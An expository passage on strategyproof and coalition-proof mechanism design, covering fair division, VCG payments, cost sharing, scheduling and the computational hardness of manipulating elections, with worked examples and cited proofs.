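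Other rules might still distribute all the goods. A computer search by Halpern and colleagues found an efficient, strategyproof rule for two people and six goods that does so and never leaves either person preferring the other's share by more than one good. With seven goods, the search did not finish in a reasonable time.

### Favours that cost nothing

The rule is not strongly group strategyproof. Suppose person 1 likes g and h, person 2 likes only h, and person 3 likes only g. With only two goods, at most two of the three people can get one they like, so the order of the people determines who does not.

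| Person | Likes | Gets if all are honest | Gets if person 1 denies liking g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g, h | g | h |
| 2 | h | h | nothing |
| 3 | g | nothing | g |

Person 1 loses nothing by lying, because the rule replaces g with h. Person 3 gains and person 2 loses. Suksompong and Teh prove the failure with a slightly larger example. They leave open whether any fair rule is strongly group strategyproof. Without the fairness requirement, a rule that ignores all reports and always makes the same division qualifies.

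When a lottery decides who gets what, this favour harms the person who does it. Halpern and colleagues also study the rule that chooses the lottery maximising the product of everybody's expected satisfaction. In the example, this rule satisfies each possible pair of people with probability 1/3, so everybody has a 2/3 chance of getting a good she likes. If person 1 denies liking g, person 3 gets g for certain and persons 1 and 2 each have a 1/2 chance of getting h, so person 1's chance falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

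Under this lottery, no coalition can raise every member's expected satisfaction by lying, and nobody would expect to do better with another person's share. The organisers can also arrange the lottery so that every division it might produce is Nash-optimal. When people share a budget instead, one person can gain by lying alone under either the egalitarian or the Nash rule.

### What singles out the Nash rule

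Fairness and efficiency alone do not require the Nash division. Suppose Ada likes goods 1 to 4 and Ben likes goods 3 to 8. The Nash division gives each of them four goods. Giving Ada goods 1 and 2 and Ben the other six is also efficient, and Ada does not envy Ben, because she likes only two of his goods, the same number she has.

Brandl and colleagues proved that, for any number of people, every strategyproof rule that satisfies the following four conditions always selects a Nash-optimal division.

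- *Envy-freeness up to one good*: if one person prefers another's share to her own, removing some single good from that share ends the envy.
- *Neutrality*: renaming the goods does not change anyone's satisfaction.
- *Minimal completeness*: the rule hands out every good that somebody likes and no others.
- *Invariance*: if a person stops approving a good she did not get, the division stays the same.

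In the example with eight goods, suppose a strategyproof rule that satisfies all four conditions gives Ada only goods 1 and 2. Ben likes all the others equally, so by neutrality Ada gets two goods whenever she approves goods 1 and 2 and any two of the rest. Now suppose she approves goods 1 to 5. If she then got a third good, say good 5, someone who liked only goods 1, 2, 4 and 5 could gain by also claiming to like good 3. This would violate strategyproofness, so Ada still gets two goods. By the same argument, she gets two when she approves goods 1 to 6. But she then likes four of Ben's goods and would still envy him if he lost one of them, which violates the first condition.

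Each condition is necessary, and so is strategyproofness. For example, serial dictatorship would qualify without the first condition. Organisers may find minimal completeness the hardest condition to accept, because it requires them to withhold goods that nobody claims.

### More than two levels of value

The positive results no longer hold once people can like some goods more than others. If a person's satisfaction is the sum of her values for the goods she receives, serial dictatorship is the only efficient and strategyproof rule. Halpern and colleagues cite this as a known result and add that three possible values per good are enough for the positive results to fail.

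Suppose Ada and Ben both value a bicycle at 2 and a guitar at 1. The product of their satisfactions is the same whoever gets the bicycle, and the tie-breaking rule gives it to Ben. If Ada claims that the guitar is worth 0 to her, the Nash rule must give her the bicycle, because otherwise her reported satisfaction would be 0. The false claim gets her a good she values at 2 instead of one she values at 1. If people could only like or not like a good, and Ada liked both, she would gain nothing from the claim, because the guitar would be worth as much to her as the bicycle.

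Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, show that rules that maximise Nash welfare or the lowest satisfaction do not even avoid obvious manipulations, meaning lies that improve a person's best or worst case. In one of their examples, three people divide four goods under the Nash rule, and Ada values the goods at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9. If she is honest, she may get only the third good, worth 2. If she reports 2, 2, 1 and 1, she can no longer get the third or fourth good alone, so her share is worth at least 2.9 whatever the others report.

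For the total objective, the answer depends on the size of the group. Psomas and Verma assume that each person's values add up to 1, so people cannot inflate every value.

Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing two goods, and the tie-breaking rule gives good 1 to Ada when both put their whole value on it. Her true values are 0.7 for good 1 and 0.3 for good 2. If she reports them honestly, Ben can get good 1 by reporting a higher value for it, leaving her with good 2, worth 0.3 to her. If she claims to value only good 1, she gets it whatever Ben reports, so her worst case rises to 0.7.

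With three or more people and a suitable tie-breaking rule, the total objective is not obviously manipulable. Two rivals can together outbid anybody on every good, so a person's worst case is to get nothing, whatever she reports. Her best case is to win every good if she comes first in the tie-breaking order, and otherwise every good but her least favourite, which she can also achieve by reporting honestly. The result does not guarantee that people who know what the others value will report honestly. It also does little to show that the rule is fair, because somebody may still get nothing.

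Some rules are fairer. In *round-robin*, people take turns to pick their favourite remaining good. The result is envy-free up to one good, and a person can sometimes gain by lying but has no obvious manipulation. Psomas and Verma also show how to turn any efficient method that is envy-free up to one good into a rule that keeps both properties and has no obvious manipulation.

### How much a coalition can gain

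When people can gain by lying, the incentive ratio again measures how much they gain. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, extend it to coalitions of up to c people with any additive values. They measure the factor by which a coalition can raise every member's satisfaction, and the factor by which it can raise one member's satisfaction without lowering any other member's.

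They compare round-robin with the Nash rule and *probabilistic serial*, two rules for goods that people can split, such as land or money. Under probabilistic serial, all people consume their favourite remaining goods at the same speed until nothing is left.

| Rule | Goods | Gain for every member | Gain for the luckiest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | divisible | 2 | c + 1 |
| Probabilistic serial | divisible | c + 1 | c + 1 |
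| Round-robin | indivisible | c + 1 | unlimited if c is at least 2 |

Under all three rules, a person who lies alone can at most double her satisfaction, so the differences appear only when people collude. A coalition of five can multiply every member's satisfaction by up to six under probabilistic serial, but by at most two under the Nash rule.

The proof for the Nash rule treats the division as a market in which everybody has one unit of play money, and prices adjust until people have spent all their money and bought all the goods. If each coalition member's satisfaction under honest reports counts as 1, her gain from the lie is at most the increase in her share's value, measured at the prices under honest reports. Goods that become cheaper after the lie cannot add to the coalition's combined gain, because outsiders spend more on them. The coalition's other goods are worth no more at the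 original prices than it pays for them after the lie, and a coalition of c members has only c units to spend. The combined gain is therefore at most c, which would double each member's satisfaction if shared equally, or raise one member's to c + 1 if she took it all.

Huang and colleagues show that coalitions can come arbitrarily close to these limits, even if every value is 0 or 1. Suppose three people like all of 100 goods and the other 97 people like all but the first three. If everyone reports honestly, each person gets the equivalent of one good. If the three colluders deny liking the first three goods, all 100 people share the other 97 equally and get 0.97 each. The rule may then give the three unclaimed goods to the colluders, which raises their shares to 1.97 each. The lie works because the rule must distribute every good. If the rule withheld unclaimed goods, each colluder would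 get only 0.97, and no coalition could make all its members better off as long as values are 0 or 1.

### Rationing a single good

People may also divide a quantity of one good, such as working hours, when each has an ideal amount and likes a share less the further it is above or below that amount. Such single-peaked preferences also make it strategyproof to choose the median of people's ideal locations on a road.

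Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo want 2, 6 and 9 hours of overtime, and only 12 are available. The *uniform rule* sets a common cap of 5 hours and gives everybody her ideal amount or the cap, whichever is smaller. Ada gets 2 hours, and Ben and Cleo get 5 each. Ben or Cleo can change the division only by asking for less than 5 hours, which hurts whoever does it. Ada has her ideal amount, so any change to her share hurts her. Nobody can help a friend without hurting herself, so the rule is strongly group strategyproof.

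*Groupstrategyproofness of the Egalitarian Mechanism for Constrained Rationing Problems* (Chandramouli and Sethuraman, 2011) extends this result to networks of suppliers and receivers in which only certain pairs can trade, as when an agency sends emergency aid or assigns patients to hospitals. The *egalitarian* rule makes the amounts as equal as efficiency and the network allow. Under this rule, no coalition can help one of its members by misreporting ideal amounts without hurting another member.

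People may also lie about whom they can trade with, which is similar to lying about which goods they like. When suppliers and receivers both have ideal amounts, no coalition of only suppliers, or of only receivers, can gain by hiding links. If all ideal amounts are 1, the model describes matching people in pairs when each person either accepts a given partner or does not, and the amount that flows between two people is the probability that they are paired.

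The result changes if the rule must meet every receiver's demand exactly, even when this forces suppliers to send more than they want. A supplier who wants to send 1 unit and is linked to two receivers who each need 1 may have to send 2, and she can reduce this to 1 by concealing a link. Chandramouli and Sethuraman prove that suppliers still cannot gain by misreporting their ideal amounts, even as a coalition.

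## Choosing with payments

If a rule places a facility by asking people how much they mind travelling, they have an incentive to exaggerate. Payments can remove this incentive. Suppose each person can put a money value on every outcome, and her net gain is the value of the chosen outcome minus what she pays. Then a strategyproof rule can maximise total value, whatever the possible outcomes are.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme

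William Vickrey described the simplest case in 1961. Several people submit sealed bids for one good, and the highest bidder wins it but pays the second-highest bid. If she paid her own bid, she would do better to bid less than the good is worth to her. If she paid nothing, everybody would bid enormous sums, as Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009) point out in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*. The second-highest bid is also what the others lose because the winner takes part, since without her the next bidder would have won the good.

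Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea to other decisions in the early 1970s. Let bᵢ(x) be the value that person i reports for outcome x. The scheme selects the outcome x\* with the largest total reported value and charges person i

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x\*).

The first term is the most the others could have had without her, and the second is what they get with her. Anyone whose report does not change the outcome pays nothing.

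To see why honesty is best, let vᵢ(x) be her true values. Her net gain is

vᵢ(x\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x\*) − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x).

Her report does not affect the last term. The other two terms add up to the total value of x\*, calculated from her true values and the others' reports. If she reports honestly, the scheme selects the outcome that maximises this sum, so she cannot gain by lying. The argument holds for any number of outcomes and any valuations. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because everybody prefers to pay less.

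### Two people who get a road for nothing

Suppose Ada and Ben each value a new road at 3, and Cleo values not having it at 10. The town should not build the road, and if everyone is honest, it doesn't. Cleo pays 6, because Ada and Ben would have gained 6 in total without her. But if Ada and Ben each claim to value the road at 11, the reported total is 22 against 10, so the town builds it.

| | Honest reports | Ada and Ben each report 11 |
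|---|---|---|
| Decision | no road | road |
| Ada's net gain | 0 | 3 |
| Ben's net gain | 0 | 3 |
| Cleo's net gain | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
| Payments to the town | 6 | 0 |
| Total, including the town | 10 | 6 |

Ada pays nothing because Ben's 11 alone would have outweighed Cleo's 10, and Ben pays nothing for the same reason. Each gains 3, and the true total falls by 4. If Ada had told this lie alone, the town would have built the road, which is worth 3 to her, and charged her 7.

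Such lies are easy to find. Any two people who would both be better off with some outcome y, for free, than with the honest result can each report a value for y that exceeds everybody else's combined values, and 0 for every other outcome. Outcome y then wins, and it would still win without either of them, so neither pays. They need only look through the list of outcomes, and a rough idea of what the others will report is enough. In round-by-round voting, by contrast, deciding whether a coalition has a profitable lie is NP-complete. (If the outcomes are themselves combinations of many decisions, the list may be too long to go through.)

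The agreement is fragile because Ben would neither gain nor lose by breaking it. If he secretly reports his true 3, the town still builds the road and he still pays nothing, but Ada has to pay 7. For dividing a public budget, *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) proposes a variant in which reporting honestly is each person's only best reply, so at least one member of any coalition would gain by breaking its agreement.

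### Why other charges do not help

The organisers could add to each person's charge any amount that depends only on the other people's reports. Honesty remains best for her because she cannot influence this amount. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that only such charges make the total objective strategyproof if the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible valuations is also possible. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, showed that none of these schemes resists joint lies, even if only one particular coalition of two or more people can form. No choice of charges therefore protects the total objective against coalitions in general.

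Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, asked which mechanisms a group can still use if they must resist coalitions. In their example, ten people decide on a public good that costs 4 per head. Seven value it at 3 and three at 10, so the total value is 51 and the cost is 40. Their version of the scheme covers the cost, and here it provides the good and charges everyone 4. The seven each lose 1, and none of them can prevent this alone. If all seven report 0, the reported total falls to 30, so the group does not provide the good and nobody pays. The seven gain 7 in total, and the other three lose 18.

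The scheme can also fail without any change in the decision. If four people value the good at 0, three at 3 and three at 10, the total is 39 and the group does not provide it. The four people at 0 must pay 3 each, because each of their reports prevented the others from having the good. If all ten report 0, the decision is the same and nobody pays.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig proved that, for a single public good, only voting rules avoid both failures. They require a rule to treat people alike and to work whatever people believe about each other. They also require strong group strategyproofness, but only against coalitions that no smaller group of members would want to betray.

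1. Suppose the group does not provide the good. If Ada lowered her reported value to 0, neither the decision nor her own payment would change. If this changed Ben's payment, one of them could do the other a free favour, either now or when Ada's true value is 0. So Ben's payment must stay the same. Lowering everybody's report to 0 in turn leads to a situation in which all people are alike and pay the same, so they must have paid the same all along. Raising reports to the maximum gives the same result for the case in which the group provides the good.
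2. Everybody therefore faces the same extra charge for having the good, and each person is for it or against it. If the decision depended on how strongly people felt, supporters could exaggerate together or opponents could understate their values together. Only the number of supporters can matter.

The theorem excludes people whose value exactly equals the extra charge. They could help either side without making themselves worse off, as indifferent voters can in an ordinary majority vote.

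Voting loses part of the total value. In the ten-person example, suppose three people value the good at 10 and the others value it at either 3 or 0. Providing it is worthwhile if at least four of the others value it at 3. But at a charge of 4, all the others vote against it, so the result is the same whether or not the good is worth providing. The organisers could charge everybody 1.1 even when they do not provide the good. The extra charge for having it would then be 2.9, so people who value it at 3 would vote in favour, but the group would waste 11 whenever the vote failed.

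### Sharing the cost of a service

Groups can keep more of the total when they can exclude people from a service, as a water or telephone network can. *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) assumes that each person reports what a connection is worth to her, and the rule decides whom to connect and what to charge. Costs are *submodular*, meaning that the cost of adding a given person never rises as more people are connected. No strategyproof rule can both maximise total value minus cost and always collect exactly the cost.

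Suppose connecting one person costs 3, two people 5 and three people 6. Ada values a connection at 4, and Ben and Cleo value it at 1.2 each. Connecting only Ada is best, with a surplus of 1. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme connects only her and charges her 3. If Ben and Cleo both report a value of 4, it connects all three and charges each of them 1, because each person's presence now appears to reduce the others' surplus by 1. Ben and Cleo gain 0.2 each and Ada gains 2. The organisers collect 3 towards a cost of 6, and the true surplus falls from 1 to 0.4.

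Moulin and Shenker compare this with rules that always cover the cost. Such a rule fixes in advance how any group of users would share its cost. It starts with everybody and drops anyone whose reported value is below her share. It then recalculates the shares for those who remain, and repeats these steps until nobody else drops out. With equal shares, each of the three would first pay 2. Ben and Cleo drop out, and Ada pays 3 alone. If Ben and Cleo both claim a value of 4, they stay in and each pay 2 for something worth 1.2 to them, so they lose by lying.

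These rules are strongly group strategyproof if nobody's share ever falls when others leave. To prove this, we compare the users after honest reports with the users after a joint lie.

- If the lie adds nobody, the new users are some or all of the old ones. Everybody who is still connected pays at least as much as before, so nobody gains.
- If the lie adds people, take the first of them to drop out under honest reports, and call her Dana. When she dropped out, everybody who is connected after the lie was still in, and her share was already more than the connection was worth to her. After the lie, the group is no larger than that, so her share is at least as high. She is therefore paying more than her true value, which can happen only if she lied. The coalition has a member who loses.

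Moulin and Shenker also cite a converse. If a strongly group strategyproof rule always covers the cost exactly, never pays its users, never charges anyone more than she offered, and admits anyone who offers enough, then it must give everybody the same net gain as some rule of this kind.

#### How much of the total is lost

The loss can be large. Suppose a service costs slightly more than 1 however many people use it, and 100 people value it at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. The total value is about 5.19, so everybody should have it. With equal shares, the hundredth person must pay slightly more than 1/100 and drops out. The ninety-ninth must then pay slightly more than 1/99 and drops out too, and so on until nobody is left. The group loses a surplus of about 4.19.

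Other ways of sharing the cost can do much worse. If the first person in a fixed order had to pay the whole cost, and the next only if she refused, 100 people who each valued the service at 1 would all refuse to pay a cost slightly above 1, and the group would lose a surplus of almost 99. Moulin and Shenker proved that the *Shapley value* has the smallest worst-case loss. It charges each person the average of what she adds to the cost over all orders in which the users could join, which gives equal shares in this example.

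Roughgarden and Sundararajan express the limit in a form that can be compared across problems. If the best outcome serves k people, the rule based on the Shapley value loses at most 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the cost of serving them. This sum grows slowly, from about 1.9 for ten people to 6.5 for a thousand. The limit does not guarantee any fixed share of the best surplus, because a rule that covers the cost may serve nobody when the best outcome is barely worth its cost.

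Most of this loss comes from covering the cost, and preventing manipulation by groups adds little. One way to measure an outcome is to add its cost to the value of the service to those left out. *Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains* (2019) restates an earlier result that, by this measure, any strategyproof rule that recovers the cost can be worse than the best outcome by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The Shapley rule's factor for k people is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which also grows logarithmically.

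The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme would serve all 100 people in the example. It would collect nothing, because the service would still be worthwhile if any one person were left out, so the organisers would have to pay the whole cost. Moulin and Shenker found that for two or three people, the largest possible loss of surplus under the Shapley rule is always smaller than the largest possible deficit under the efficient scheme. For larger groups, either can be larger.

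### When members can pay each other

Strong group strategyproofness does not stop a coalition from misreporting if members who gain can compensate those who lose. Suppose a service costs 1 in total, Ada values it at 2 and Ben at 0.4, and users share the cost equally. Ben refuses to pay 0.5, so Ada pays 1 alone. If she gives Ben 0.2 to claim a value of 0.5, both get the service for 0.5 each. Ben gains 0.1 and Ada gains 0.3. Here the bribe raises the true surplus from 1 to 1.4.

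Side payments also make Vickrey's auction vulnerable to collusion, though it is group strategyproof without them. If Ada values a painting at 10, Ben at 9 and Cleo at 2, Ada wins and pays 9. If Ben bids 0 instead, she pays 2 and can share the 7 she saves with him. The seller receives 7 less, but the painting still goes to the person who values it most. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds more generally that colluders in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction never win more items than they would by bidding honestly, and that total value falls substantially only when coalitions are large.

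In *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, Goldberg and Hartline (2004) found that when each person either gets what she wants or does not, only *posted prices* prevent any pair from raising its combined net gain by colluding. Under posted prices, the organisers offer each person a price that does not depend on anybody's bid, and she accepts or declines it.

The proof divides any increase in Ada's bid into steps of size s. If Ada's true value is at the start of a step, overbidding by s costs her at most s times the resulting increase in her probability of winning. The step cannot raise Ben's expected net gain by more than this, or the two could profit together. Over all the steps, her probability of winning rises by at most 1, so Ben gains at most s in total. Since s can be as small as we like, he gains nothing. By the same reasoning, lowering her bid cannot help him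 either, so his expected net gain does not depend on her bid.

Goldberg and Hartline show that if all values lie between 1 and 1,000, an organiser who sets prices before seeing any bids can expect, in the worst case, less than a sixth of the profit that the best single price would bring. They get better results by requiring only that a small coalition very probably has no profitable lie. The organiser estimates something about the whole group, such as how many people would pay a given price, rounds the estimate randomly, and sets prices from the rounded figure. Five people among thousands can barely change the estimate, so they will probably not change the rounded figure or the prices.

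### Roberts's theorem

Payments make the total objective strategyproof, but they help little with the other objectives. Suppose Ben reports that option a is worth 4 to him and b is worth 9, and consider two possible sets of values for Ada.

| Ada's values | Lowest value under a | Lowest value under b | Product under a | Product under b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: 5, b: 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 18 | a |
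| a: 10, b: 6 | 4 | 6 | 40 | 54 | b |

The worst-off objective, leximin and Nash welfare all choose a in the first case and b in the second. For a given report by Ben, Ada's payment can depend only on the outcome, since otherwise she would misreport to get the same outcome for less. Suppose a costs her d more than b. In the first case, a is worth 3 more to her than b, so she reports honestly only if d is at most 3. In the second case, a is worth 4 more, so she reports honestly only if d is at least 4. No payments satisfy both conditions.

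Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that this difficulty is general. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) states his result for a finite set of at least three options, where each person may value each option at any number and every option wins for some reports. If payments can make a rule strategyproof, there are non-negative weights λᵢ, not all zero, and a constant κ(x) for each option, such that the rule always selects an option with the largest value of

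Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ(x) + κ(x).

The weights may favour some people and the constants may favour some options. If only one weight is positive and the constants are equal, the rule is a dictatorship. Under the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules without payments. With payments, rules that maximise weighted totals can also be strategyproof.

The proof starts from a consequence of strategyproofness. If a rule selects x, and each person's value for x then rises relative to every other option, the rule must still select x. The worst-off objective violates this condition. Between the two cases in the table, the amount by which Ada prefers a to b rises from 3 to 4. Suppose Ben's value for a also rises, from 4 to 4.5, so that he prefers b by less than before. Both people's values for a have then risen relative to b, but the choice moves from a to b,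 because the lowest value is 4.5 under a and 6 under b. The rest of the proof shows that the same weights must apply to the comparisons between all pairs of options. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan give shorter versions in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*.

The theorem fails when there are only two options, as Marchant and Mishra recall in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*. Majority voting is then strategyproof without payments, but it does not maximise a weighted total of people's values. The theorem also does not apply when people's values are restricted, as they are when each person cares only about her own share of the goods or the work.

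### Scheduling jobs on machines

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied a scheduling problem of this kind in 1999. Each of n companies owns a machine, and only the company knows how long its machine would take to do each of a set of jobs. Time costs the company money, so the organisers pay it for the jobs it does. The organisers want to minimise the time taken by the busiest machine, which is the worst-off objective applied to burdens.

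The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme minimises total time instead. It gives each job to the fastest machine and pays the owner the second-lowest reported time. Suppose each of n jobs takes 1 hour on machine 1 and slightly more on any other. The scheme gives them all to machine 1, which takes n hours, although the machines could finish in little more than an hour by taking one job each. The longest time is never more than n times the optimum, because it is at most the total time, and the smallest possible total is at most n times the smallest possible longest time.

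Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better ratio than n. They proved a lower bound of 2. Over the next two decades other researchers raised it only to 3, before proving one that grows with the square root of n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. The theorem holds even if the organisers have unlimited computing power, so the whole loss comes from requiring strategyproofness.

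The proof looks for a set of jobs that traps the rule.

1. One machine, the root, can do every job. Each of the other n − 1 machines, the leaves, can do one of the jobs in time z, and nobody else can do that job in a reasonable time.
2. The root at first needs no time for any of these jobs. For each one, there is a threshold, which is the longest time the root could report for that job alone and still receive it.
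3. The proof finds jobs whose thresholds add up to almost (n − 1)z, and for which the root still receives all of them when its times rise almost to the thresholds together. This is the hard part, because a rule may take some jobs away when several times rise at once. The proof starts with many similar jobs between the root and each leaf and shows that a suitable selection exists.
4. The root now needs almost (n − 1)z. One more job that only the root can do adds z, which brings its time to about nz. If each leaf did its own job, every machine would finish in z.

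Lotteries roughly halve the best possible ratio. Wang, Xu and Zhang proved in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) that the ratio is still at least (n + 1)/2 if honesty need only maximise each company's expected net payment. Li proved the same bound in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (2026) and found a rule that achieves it for seven or more machines. With ten machines, the best possible ratio is therefore 10 without a lottery and 5.5 with one.

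Li's argument also uses a root and leaves. There are n − 1 shared jobs, each of which takes an hour on either the root or its own leaf, and one more job that takes an hour and can only run on the root. If a shared job were the only job, a rule that treats machines alike would give it to the root with probability 1/2. Li shows that if a rule has a guarantee for every number of jobs, there is another rule with the same guarantee under which these probabilities do not depend on the other jobs. The root's expected work is then 1 + (n − 1)/2 hours, although the machines could finish all the jobs in one hour.

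The loss disappears if each company's only secret is the speed of its machine and the organisers know the size of each job. Christodoulou and colleagues note that a strategyproof rule can then minimise the longest time exactly, if we ignore the computation needed.

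## Electing one winner from rankings, and whether hardness protects

Most elections involve no payments, and in many of them voters rank the candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies, so under every non-dictatorial rule that allows three or more candidates to win, some voter can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking. The remaining questions are how hard such a lie is to find, how often one exists and how much the voter gains from it.

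The *Borda rule*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, elects the candidate with the most points. With m candidates, each ballot gives m − 1 points to the candidate in first place, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. If a voter's satisfaction with a winner is the number of candidates she ranks below it, this rule maximises total satisfaction.

A single voter can gain by lying under this rule. Suppose Ada and two others rank a first, b second and c third, while two more voters rank b first, c second and a third. Candidate b beats a by 7 points to 6. If Ada moves b to the bottom of her ballot, a and b tie at 6, and a, her favourite, wins the alphabetical tie-break. Menton and Singh (2018), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, recall Borda's reply to this criticism, that he intended his scheme only for honest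 men.

### Making a chosen candidate win

Computer scientists usually ask whether the members of a coalition, given everybody else's ballots, can fill in their own so that a particular candidate p wins. The members' true preferences don't matter to this question. A profitable coalitional manipulation, by contrast, can elect any candidate, provided every member strictly prefers that candidate to the one who would win if the members voted honestly.

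A fast method for the first question also answers the second, because the coalition can try each candidate whom all its members prefer to the winner under honest voting. Under the Borda rule, a fast method for the second question also answers the first. Suppose every member ranks p first and w second, where w is the rival with the most points from the other ballots. If they vote honestly, w stays ahead of all the other rivals, so either p or w wins. If w wins, p is the only candidate they prefer to w, so they can gain by lying exactly when they can make p win.

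### Two ballots that have to differ

*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with four candidates. One sincere voter ranks them a, c, b, p from best to worst, and another ranks them b, a, c, p. Two other voters want p to win, and ties go to p.

| Ballots counted | a | b | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sincere ballots | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
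| With p, a, b, c twice | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| With p, c, a, b and p, b, c, a | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the two voters both put p first and rank the others a, b, c, then a wins with 9 points. They do better by ranking the others differently from each other. Their first places give p 6 points, so for p to win they can give a at most 1 point, b at most 2 and c at most 3. These limits add up to 6, which is the number of points the two ballots must give the rivals, so each rival must receive exactly its limit. Two identical ballots never work, because they would give one rival 4 points.

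A simple greedy method builds the ballots one at a time. Each ballot puts p first and ranks the rest from weakest to strongest on the points so far. The first ballot is therefore p, c, b, a, which brings all three rivals to 5 points. The second brings p to 6, so each rival can gain only one point without passing p, but one of them must get 2 and reach 7. A third ballot leaves all the rivals at 7 and brings p to 9. The greedy method needs three liars where two are enough, because it evens out the rivals' scores too early.

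Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, proved that if a coalition can make p win, the greedy method finds ballots that do so when the coalition has one more member. If votes have different weights, the extra member needs a weight equal to the largest in the coalition.

The proof is about the group of strong rivals whom the greedy method always ranks at the bottom. No ballots can give this group fewer points in total, so any joint lie that elects p must raise p's score above the group's average. Most of the proof shows that the greedy method keeps the scores in this group close together. The strongest rival's score is therefore not far above the average, and one extra ballot is enough to make up the difference.

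Anyone can therefore find the size of the smallest coalition that could elect p, with an error of at most one person. If the greedy method needs s members, the true minimum is s or s − 1, and the only computationally hard part is deciding which.

### Where the search is hard and where it is easy

Under the Borda rule, the greedy method finds a successful ballot for a single liar whenever one exists. With two liars, the problem is NP-complete. Davies and colleagues proved this at the same time as Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, whose proof appears in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*. Betzler and colleagues showed that the problem is hard with three other ballots or any larger number. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) lists the case of two other ballots as open.

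Both proofs start from a puzzle. Given n whole numbers that add up to n(n + 1), can we write the numbers from 1 to n in two rows, each in any order, so that the columns add up to the given numbers? For 3, 4 and 5, the rows 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 work. The puzzle is NP-complete.

Davies and colleagues translate it into an election with n + 3 candidates.

1. One rival is so far ahead that p can only tie with him if both liars put p first and him last.
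2. There is one rival for each given number, and that number is the most points the rival can take without overtaking p.
3. A weak candidate can safely take any number of points. The n rivals in step 2 can take only n(n + 1) in total, so the weak candidate must take all the rest, which requires second place on both ballots.
4. The liars must now give the n rivals the scores 1 to n on each ballot, and each rival must get exactly his number. The two ballots are a solution to the puzzle.

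The difficulty thus comes from the lack of slack, as in the four-candidate example. If each rival can take m − 2 points, two liars need no search. They both put p first, then one ranks the rivals in any order and the other reverses that order, which gives every rival exactly m − 2 points.

The proof also needs many candidates, since the problem can be solved quickly for any fixed number of them. But if votes have different weights, as in a shareholders' meeting, the problem is NP-hard with only three candidates.

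When it elects one person, the *single transferable vote* is also called instant-runoff voting. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that, under this method, deciding whether a single voter can make her candidate win is NP-complete.

Menton and Singh's version of the proof starts from another covering problem. Given 3k items and n sets of three items each, the problem is to decide whether some k of the sets together contain every item exactly once. In the election, the liar wants candidate c to win.

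1. Candidate c starts with 12n votes and the main rival, w, with 12n − 1. All the ballots that do not start with c rank w above c, so c can win only if w drops out before receiving anybody else's votes.
2. Each item has a candidate with 12n − 2 votes, all of which would pass to w. Every item candidate therefore needs two more votes to outlast w.
3. Each set has two minor candidates who are tied near the bottom. The liar's vote decides which of them drops out first, and this settles whether the set's three item candidates get two votes each.
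4. When the minor candidate she supported drops out in turn, her ballot passes to the next pair. A single ballot thus makes n decisions in a row.
5. Another candidate who must outlast w starts 2(n − k) votes short of 12n and gains two for every set she does not choose, so she can choose at most k sets.

She succeeds only if her k sets cover all the items.

The search is easy under *Schulze's rule*, which Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation use. For each pair of candidates, the rule counts the margin by which voters prefer one to the other. A chain of such comparisons from x to y is as strong as its narrowest margin. Candidate x wins if, for every rival y, the strongest chain from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest chain from y to x.

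*Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) gives a fast method for a coalition of any size to manipulate the rule. If any combination of false ballots elects p, then p also wins when all the members cast the same ballot, so they don't need to coordinate different ballots, as they may have to under the Borda rule. The method builds this ballot by putting p first and ordering the other candidates so that no strongest chain from p gets weaker and no strongest chain back to p gets stronger. Election organisers can also use the method during a count to check whether the missing ballots could still change the result.

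### The case for and against hardness as a barrier

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick first suggested that voters who cannot find a profitable lie will vote truthfully. Fifteen candidates allow about 1.3 trillion rankings, too many for a voter to try. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, cite a laboratory experiment suggesting that the effort of working out a profitable ballot can deter voters from manipulating instant-runoff voting.

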